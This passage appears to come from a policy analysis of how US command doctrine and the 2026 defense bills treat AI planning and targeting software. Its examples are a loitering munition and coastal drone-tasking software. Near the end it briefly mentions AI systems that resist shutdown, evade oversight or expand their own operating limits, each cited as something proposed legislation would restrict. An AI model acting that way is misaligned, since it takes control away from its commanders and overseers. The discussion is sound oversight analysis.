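Delegating a decision to a single weapon moves it outward from headquarters. Giving machines more authority can also centralize a force, when software makes choices for all unit commanders that they used to make themselves.

If the commander ordered the munition only to report vehicles, the table would no longer list its right to attack, even though the machine had not changed. Few of the other frameworks distinguish a machine's permissions from its capabilities so directly.

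A list of decision rights can also show scope, but only if the analyst names the forces each right covers. The entry "may assign units" would still be accurate if the software could assign ten times as many units. The echelon view has the same weakness.

### Formal command relationships in the US military

The US military has its own terms for rights over forces, partly set by law. The legal chain of command for operations runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, who each lead the forces for a region or a function such as transport. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff passes orders between the secretary and these commanders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains.

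The Department of Defense dictionary and joint doctrine define four main relationships between commanders and forces:

| Relationship | What it lets the holder do | Who may hold it | Can the holder delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant command | Organize and employ forces, assign tasks, and direct operations, joint training and logistics | A combatant commander | No |
| Operational control | Organize and employ forces, assign tasks, designate objectives, and direct operations and joint training | A commander at or below combatant command level | Yes, to a subordinate commander |
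| Tactical control | Direct movements and maneuvers for an assigned mission or task | A commander at or below combatant command level | Yes, to a subordinate commander |
| Support | Receive another force's help and usually set its priorities and timing | A commander whom a common superior has named as "supported" | No; the superior sets the terms |

Suppose a brigade makes eight drones available to a coastal commander. With operational control, the commander could give the drones new missions. With tactical control for a reconnaissance mission, the commander could direct where they fly on that mission, but could not use them as radio relays. If the brigade only supports the commander, it keeps the drones and decides which ones to send, while the commander can say which sectors matter most and when they need watching.

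Operational control normally excludes changes to a unit's "internal organization". The U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON* notes that doctrine does not define the term, so it may be unclear whether the commander could split the eight drones among several units. Planning software that assigns drones one by one could raise this question many times a day.

### What Delegation B hands over without a transfer

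Delegation B changes no formal relationships. The commander keeps operational control of the force, because only a commander can hold it. Formally, the software resembles a staff officer who issues orders in the commander's name.

In practice, the software exercises several of the powers in the table. When it decides which units cover which sector, it organizes and employs forces and assigns their tasks, and these powers make up most of operational control. When it moves drones from one sector to another, it does what an officer with tactical control would do. Its ranking of the 50 targets resembles a supported commander's power to set priorities for another force, such as a missile battery.

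The commander still designates the objectives, and another officer approves the strikes. The software also has no power over joint training or logistics. Operational control includes joint training but does not by itself include logistics.

To see what the software changed, a reviewer would have to check which orders take effect without a person's acceptance, because the command relationships are the same as before.

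The formal relationships still limit what the software may properly do, because commanders cannot delegate more authority than they hold. Suppose another force has lent, under tactical control, eight of the 24 drones for a mission to watch the southern sectors. Only 16 drones are free to go elsewhere, so sending 20 north would take at least four of the borrowed drones away from their mission. A staff officer would probably know the terms of the loan, but someone would have to enter them into the software.

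### Formal rights and real influence

Alberts writes that when an organization drifts from its chosen approach into another, commanders and staffs usually believe the chosen one is still working as intended. The evidence for this is limited to case studies and anecdotes, but the mistake is easy to imagine in an organization that uses software.

Suppose the commander in Delegation B takes back the software's right to assign units and requires the staff to accept each plan before it takes effect. The software produces 12 plans an hour, but the staff need ten minutes to examine one, so they can examine only six an hour. They must ignore the other six or accept them unread. If they accept them, the staff hold the formal right to assign units, but the software still decides where many of them go.

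Software can also have a decision right but little influence if crews distrust it and ignore its orders. An analysis of decision rights therefore needs evidence about what people do as well as what the rules allow.

### A theory built for human organizations

Commanders who spread decision rights among people rely on training, trust and a shared understanding of the goal. NATO's researchers acknowledged that a commander might one day have hundreds or thousands of software agents, which would make decisions much faster than people. They said that how to integrate such agents with human forces was an open question.

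Alberts draws on a 2004 list of ten challenges for making automation a good team member. The challenges include making people and agents predictable to one another and ensuring that people can redirect the agents. Militaries were already giving machines decision rights, so Alberts expected that militaries would have to work with many machines that could not meet most of these challenges.

A later NATO research group turned some of these concerns into hypotheses, which *Agile Multi-Domain C2* (2018) presents as preliminary. One is that giving decision rights to machines does not change an organization's position in the approach space. If that is true, a headquarters run by a program could have the same position as one run by a colonel, and a regulator would need a separate label to tell them apart. Another is that organizations that delegate to machines become more efficient while an operation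 goes as planned but less efficient when the situation changes. This pattern resembles the disputed lumberjack effect.

Measurement is difficult even without machines. Researchers have developed numerical scales for the three dimensions, but NATO's 2013 report did not set boundaries between the five approaches. Researchers also had no agreed way to describe the set of situations to which commanders should match an approach, which the 2018 slides call "just a fluffy cloud".

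Software makes measurement even harder. If each of the 63 units in Delegation B sent the software a status message every second, it would receive 226,800 messages an hour. Counting messages would make these links look far more important than a conversation between two officers, even if few of the messages affected a decision.

It is also unclear how many decision nodes a program contains. Engineers could divide the software into six agents, one for each sector of the coast, which would make decision rights appear more widely spread. But six copies of the same code could all make the same mistake, while six officers would be more likely to disagree.

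### Proposals for AI agents on military staffs

An AI agent is software that can carry out a task in several steps without instructions for each one. NATO C2COE, the alliance's center of expertise on command and control, wrote in August 2026 that current practice links authority and responsibility closely to a person's position in the organization. AI agents have no obvious place in a military hierarchy because an agent could do a planning officer's work without holding the officer's post.

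The center also worked with the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) on JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming*, a study of command at the operational level, where commanders direct forces across a campaign. The study examines how people and intelligent systems could work as "cognitive teammates" to understand events better and make decisions faster. The term "teammate" does not specify who may decide, since a teammate can be a subordinate, an equal or a superior.

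The 2018 NATO slides were more explicit about authority. They described organizations that grant "significant decision rights" to non-human collaborators, and raised the questions of how far those rights should depend on people's trust in the machine and whether people could intervene in time.

In a column for The Cipher Brief, Gagnard proposes that commanders assign a "framework of authority" to autonomous systems. Gagnard argues that machines will make decisions in any case, so the debate should be about how to define their authority legally and ethically. Gagnard leaves the framework's contents largely to each commander's assessment of risk. The column's examples are more about authority to engage targets than authority to direct other units.

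American policy gives AI agents little formal standing because the White House memorandum of June 2026 defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. An agent could still issue orders on a commander's behalf, so the commander would need to specify which orders it may issue.

A written delegation could do this by combining Gagnard's framework with the information Alberts considers necessary. For the software in Delegation B, it might look like this:

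| Item | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Move 24 drones among six sectors and put 50 targets in order |
| Limits | Move no more than four drones in any hour without approval; keep borrowed drones in the south |
| Information | Receive reports from every unit, and show staff the reason for each move |
| Contacts | Send orders to drone units but not to launchers |
| Override | The operations officer can cancel any order |
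| Duration | Six hours |

Suppose the force starts with 12 drones in the north and 12 in the south. The software would have to move eight drones to put 20 in the north, and the hourly limit would spread those moves over at least an hour. The delay would give staff more time to notice a mistake, but it would also slow the response to a real landing in the north. A commander who expected a sudden attack might accept a higher limit.

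### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the American military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. "Autonomous" refers to the systems the command would oversee, though the name could suggest that a machine will be in charge. A general or admiral would lead the headquarters, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice by 7 January 2027, Vincent reports.

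The command's approved mission is mainly to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces. Hegseth also wants it to have some powers that normally belong to a military service, and officials plan to discuss with Congress its authority over acquisition. A memo on 30 November called for directions to the services on careers in robotics. None of this determines whether people or software will assign the drones in combat.

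Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on control of the military describes such components as forces from one service subordinate to a combatant commander.

A new unified combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The head of a combatant command would have full combatant command authority over its assigned forces, while the head of a headquarters without that status would have only the powers the secretary delegated.

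Under either arrangement, the commander could have human staff assign every drone or use software like that in Delegation B. Any existing headquarters, even one with no drones, could make the same choice between staff and software for directing its units. An infantry brigade whose companies took their orders from planning software would be more machine-directed than a thousand drones assigned by human officers.

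## The 2026 House proposal to classify AI used in planning

A bill before the US Congress would require the Pentagon to write policy for software that helps plan attacks, even if it is not part of a weapon. This is section 1513 of the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Its wording comes from the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a May 2026 draft by the subcommittee responsible for cyber and information technology.

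### AI planning in the war with Iran

The proposal appeared while the United States was using AI to plan strikes on Iran. Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon used many AI decision-support systems in the war, including for strike planning. He calls the House proposal a "big change" because it would require some governance of those systems too.

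According to Clark, planners used to propose a kill chain for destroying a particular target, but now they ask software to decide what to attack and what to attack it with, and then to build the kill chains. These tasks belong to phases 2 to 4 of the joint targeting cycle. An officer who accepts all of the software's output without examining it has given the software much of the influence that comes with force authority.

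Clark also worries about the loss of checks. A conventional plan passes through many people with different expertise. A fuel specialist, for instance, might notice that the aircraft in a plan cannot reach their target and return. AI may also account for fuel, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision.

The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff manage targets. Clark does not name the systems planners used against Iran, or give figures for their speed, the staff they replaced or the number of targets they proposed. The account is one analyst's description of a trend, and Clark does not report how often officers changed or rejected the software's output.

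Two sections of the House bill may give Congress better evidence, though neither section's title mentions AI. According to the table of contents reproduced by Bill Sponsor, one section is on publishing an inspector general's findings about "certain targeting operations", and the other calls for a report on the investigation of civilian harm at the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School.

### What section 1513 would require

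The secretary of defense would have one year from the bill's enactment to update policy on two groups of systems. The first is autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The second is systems that use AI and are meant to support, recommend or "materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The section names four uses that belong in the second group:

- operational planning
- target development
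- weaponeering, which means matching weapons to targets and estimating their effects
- engagement recommendation, which means advising whether to attack.

The proposal would require the secretary to revise Directive 3000.09 but would also allow separate policies, so planning software would not have to go through a review designed for weapons. This is more flexible than the description in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which calls the proposal an order to extend the directive to mission planning.

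The policy must include criteria for sorting systems into categories, and rules for approving, testing and overseeing each category. It must also cover how operators can intervene, how investigators can trace a decision afterward, and how often officials reexamine an approved system.

Section 1513 does not set any of these rules itself, so a secretary could comply by putting nearly all planning software in a category that requires only good records. The main safeguard would be a requirement that the Pentagon tell Congress at least twice a year through 2032 which systems and "use cases" it had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

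The reference to use cases is helpful because one program can do very different jobs. Officials could put the same software in a low category when it schedules fuel deliveries and a high one when it assigns missile batteries.

### The four sorting criteria

The secretary must sort systems by "such factors as" mission context, autonomy, human involvement and operational consequence, wording that lets officials add others. The draft defines none of the four factors. The questions in the table are one way to apply them.

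| Criterion | What an official might ask | Closest earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Mission context | Is the system defending a ship at sea or planning strikes near a town? | Environmental complexity in ALFUS |
| Autonomy | Which tasks can the system do without a person? | Levels and stages of automation |
| Human involvement | Who approves, watches or can cancel its decisions? | Human in, on or out of the loop |
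| Operational consequence | What happens to the operation if the system is wrong? | The four-stage model's cost of an error |

The criteria of autonomy and human involvement would measure the same property if officials defined autonomy as the absence of human involvement. The two would be more useful if autonomy meant what a system can do and human involvement meant what people do while it operates. A munition that could attack alone but had to wait for human approval would then rate high on both. If a commander let it attack without approval, its rating for human involvement would fall and its rating for autonomy would stay the same.

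Operational consequence is the most important addition. The Pentagon's directive and the Red Cross definition both classify systems by who selects and attacks a target, which is the same whether software directs two drones or 2,000. But if software sends two drones to the wrong sector, a commander loses a little information, while if it sends 2,000, the enemy may be able to land unopposed.

An official could measure consequence by how many units a decision moves, how many attacks it affects, and how long it takes to undo. Suppose the coast in Delegation B is 120 kilometers long and the drones fly at 80 kilometers an hour. A drone would need an hour and a half to fly from the northern end to the southern end, so drones sent to the wrong place could take that long to return after the order was canceled.

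But a decision that is narrow in scope can have large consequences, as the example of a munition that attacks a dam shows. Officials would also have to decide how to compare different kinds of harm, since the commander can recall misplaced drones but cannot reverse a mistaken killing. Section 1513 allows officials to give the most weight to reversibility, which might put Delegation A in the higher category, or to the number of units, which would put Delegation B there.

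The proposal also partly addresses a weakness of the four-stage model, whose profiles stay the same when a commander connects approved software to ten times as many units. The policy must include procedures for fielding a system after material changes to its software, models, data or "operational context". Such an increase could reasonably count as a change in operational context, although the draft does not mention the size of the force.

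### How far does "materially influence" reach?

The word "materially" suggests a minimum threshold, but it applies only to "influence". The proposal also covers systems that support a decision, and it sets no threshold for "support". The lower limit of coverage therefore depends more on whether a system uses AI, whether anyone intended it to help with decisions about force, and how closely those decisions relate to the use of force.

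| System | Would section 1513 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A digital map that shows every report it receives | No, if it uses no AI |
| A map on which AI merges and filters reports | Probably, because it supports decisions |
| AI that ranks 50 targets | Yes, as target development |
| AI that proposes a weapon for each target | Yes, as weaponeering |
| AI that assigns units without anyone accepting the plan | Yes, as operational planning |
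| A general-purpose chatbot that a planner consults | Unclear |

A map can influence a decision more than an explicit recommendation does, because an officer can ignore a recommendation but cannot consider a report that the map omits. Suppose AI hides every report it rates below 70 percent for reliability. It rates 30 sightings in the north at 75 percent and ten in the south at 65 percent. The commander's map shows only the 30 sightings in the north, and the commander may move the force in response, although the software recommended nothing.

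The verbs "support" and "recommend" may not fit a planning program that issues orders by itself, because they describe help with someone else's decision and there may be no other decision-maker. The draft probably covers such a program anyway, since it names operational planning, but adding "make" to the list of verbs would be clearer.

The chatbot is hard to classify because the draft covers systems "intended" to help with decisions about force but gives examples of systems "used" for planning. A developer may build a model to summarize documents, and a planner may then use it to rank targets. Section 1512 of the same draft makes this more likely because it aims to put new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Those platforms serve many parts of the department rather than a single mission, so an official could approve a model without considering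 how planners might use it.

The term "artificial intelligence-enabled" could also leave a gap, because section 1513 does not define AI. Section 1501 of the draft, on reporting AI incidents, uses a definition from a 2020 law. The policy might not cover the simple program that sends four drones to each sector if officials did not regard it as AI.

Staff could test for material influence by planning the same operation with and without the software. If the two plans differed in their targets or unit locations, the influence would be material. The test would be too slow to use on every program, but it would measure how a system affects decisions instead of relying on its label.

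### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in June. Section 1513 of that bill concerns parts for nuclear missiles, so "Section 1513" refers to the AI proposal only in the House bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and "AI capabilities" into law. A later secretary could rewrite a policy issued under the House proposal, but changing a review required by law would need another act of Congress.

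The Senate text centers on human judgment over the use of force. The Arms Control Association reports that it would keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It makes these phrases more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control. The system must also keep records of how it selected targets and give operators enough data to monitor it.

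| | House subcommittee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Systems that affect decisions about force | Human judgment and responsibility when using force |
| Planning software | Named explicitly | Possibly covered as an "AI capability" |
| Form | Orders the secretary to write policy | Puts standards and a review process into law |
| Sorting by consequence | Required | Not among the reported standards |
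| Prohibited uses | None | Includes the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

The Senate standards would help in reviewing part of Delegation B, since a record of why the software ranked one target above another could reveal a mistake. They are less suited to reviewing the movement of units, because a record of target selection might not show why 20 drones went north.

The nuclear ban has a similar limit. It would keep AI out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the launch decision personally while choosing from options that AI had prepared. In a separate bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

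The Senate committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association, and the committee's summary calls for AI agents across the department "at scale and speed". The committee would also have a senior official oversee an assessment of whether reliance on AI is eroding essential military skills. That assessment is relevant to planning because officers who no longer make plans themselves may become worse at judging the software's plans.

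A Senate bill introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, draws the boundary differently. It would cover AI that generates or recommends "targets or courses of action", but only within autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems, so planning software in a separate headquarters system would probably fall outside it. The bill would also make a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and prohibit a system from expanding its own geographic or time limits without human authorization.

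An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would classify some AI by its behavior. Its category of "unacceptable risk to human control" includes systems that have shown they can resist shutdown or evade oversight. The category would cover such a system whatever its function, but it would not cover a program that stayed under human control and still put the whole force in the wrong place.

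### Could the rules slow useful tools?

Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI for mission planning needs legislative oversight "at a minimum". But he worries that unnecessary restrictions could cause missed opportunities, and expects they would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves.

This is a practical concern because software changes faster than weapons do. Suppose a developer updates a planning model every 30 days, and every update needs a full review that takes 45 days. The military would always be using an outdated version, which may contain errors the developer has already corrected.

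The House draft is written to avoid this. It calls for "operationally responsive" requirements, allows conditional or temporary use, and does not require the Pentagon to suspend any current program while it writes the policy. Officials would also have to report any significant effects on purchasing and programs, so Congress would learn of serious delays.

These provisions could also weaken the policy. The committee's summary refers to "rapid revalidation", which implies rechecking a changed system, but the operative wording calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after a material change. An official could satisfy that wording with very little checking. A sensible compromise would be to retest an updated model automatically on a fixed set of past planning problems, and send it to human reviewers if its plans changed substantially or if it gained control of more units.

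Review also requires people and money. The Senate text would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that systems work against adaptive enemies. According to the Arms Control Association, this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither text appears to have become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. The full House passed it on 22 July by 216 to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes most of the opposition to Democrats' objections to the war with Iran rather than to the AI provisions. The House also arranged to attach the bill to disputed voter identification legislation, which made it harder to pass in the Senate.

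The House may have changed section 1513 before that vote, so the wording discussed above is certain only for the subcommittee's draft.

Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's defense policy bill on 14 July, also over the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees on 6 October. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the authorization by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

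No available source shows a compromise text or a final vote. Both chambers must pass the same version before the president can sign it, and any bill unfinished when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Negotiators could combine the House's categories with the Senate's standards for human judgment, since the two do not conflict, or they could drop the planning provision and keep only the rules for weapons.

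### Delegations A and B under the two texts

| Criterion | Delegation A | Delegation B: directing the force | Delegation B: striking a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group in section 1513 | Autonomous weapon | AI used for operational planning and target development | AI used for engagement recommendation |
| Mission context | Hunting vehicles, on an empty or busy road | Defending a coast | Attacking targets from a list |
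| Autonomy | High | High | Low |
| Human involvement | None after launch | Staff may cancel orders | An officer approves every strike |
| Operational consequence | Usually one vehicle | 63 units and 50 targets | Usually one target |

Section 1513 covers both delegations if the planning software counts as AI. Under the Pentagon's current directive, Delegation B doesn't need the senior review because an officer approves each strike. Under the House proposal, that approval would earn the software a high rating for human involvement in strikes, but the software would still need a separate category for directing the force.

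The result depends on whether officials rate the software's two jobs separately. If they scored autonomy, lack of human involvement and consequence from 1 to 3, the munition (Delegation A) might score 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 7. For the software (Delegation B), directing the force might score 3, 2 and 3, for a total of 8, while proposing strikes might score 1 on each, for a total of 3. Rated separately, directing the force would rank above the munition. If officials averaged the software's two totals, the software would score 5.5 and rank below the munition.

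The Senate text could affect Delegation A more. The munition sends nothing back and its commander cannot intervene after launch, so it would have difficulty meeting the standards for supervision, monitoring and manual control. The Pentagon could argue that the 30-minute limit is a way of ending the operation, but a limit set before launch does not let anyone respond to a bus that enters the area ten minutes later.
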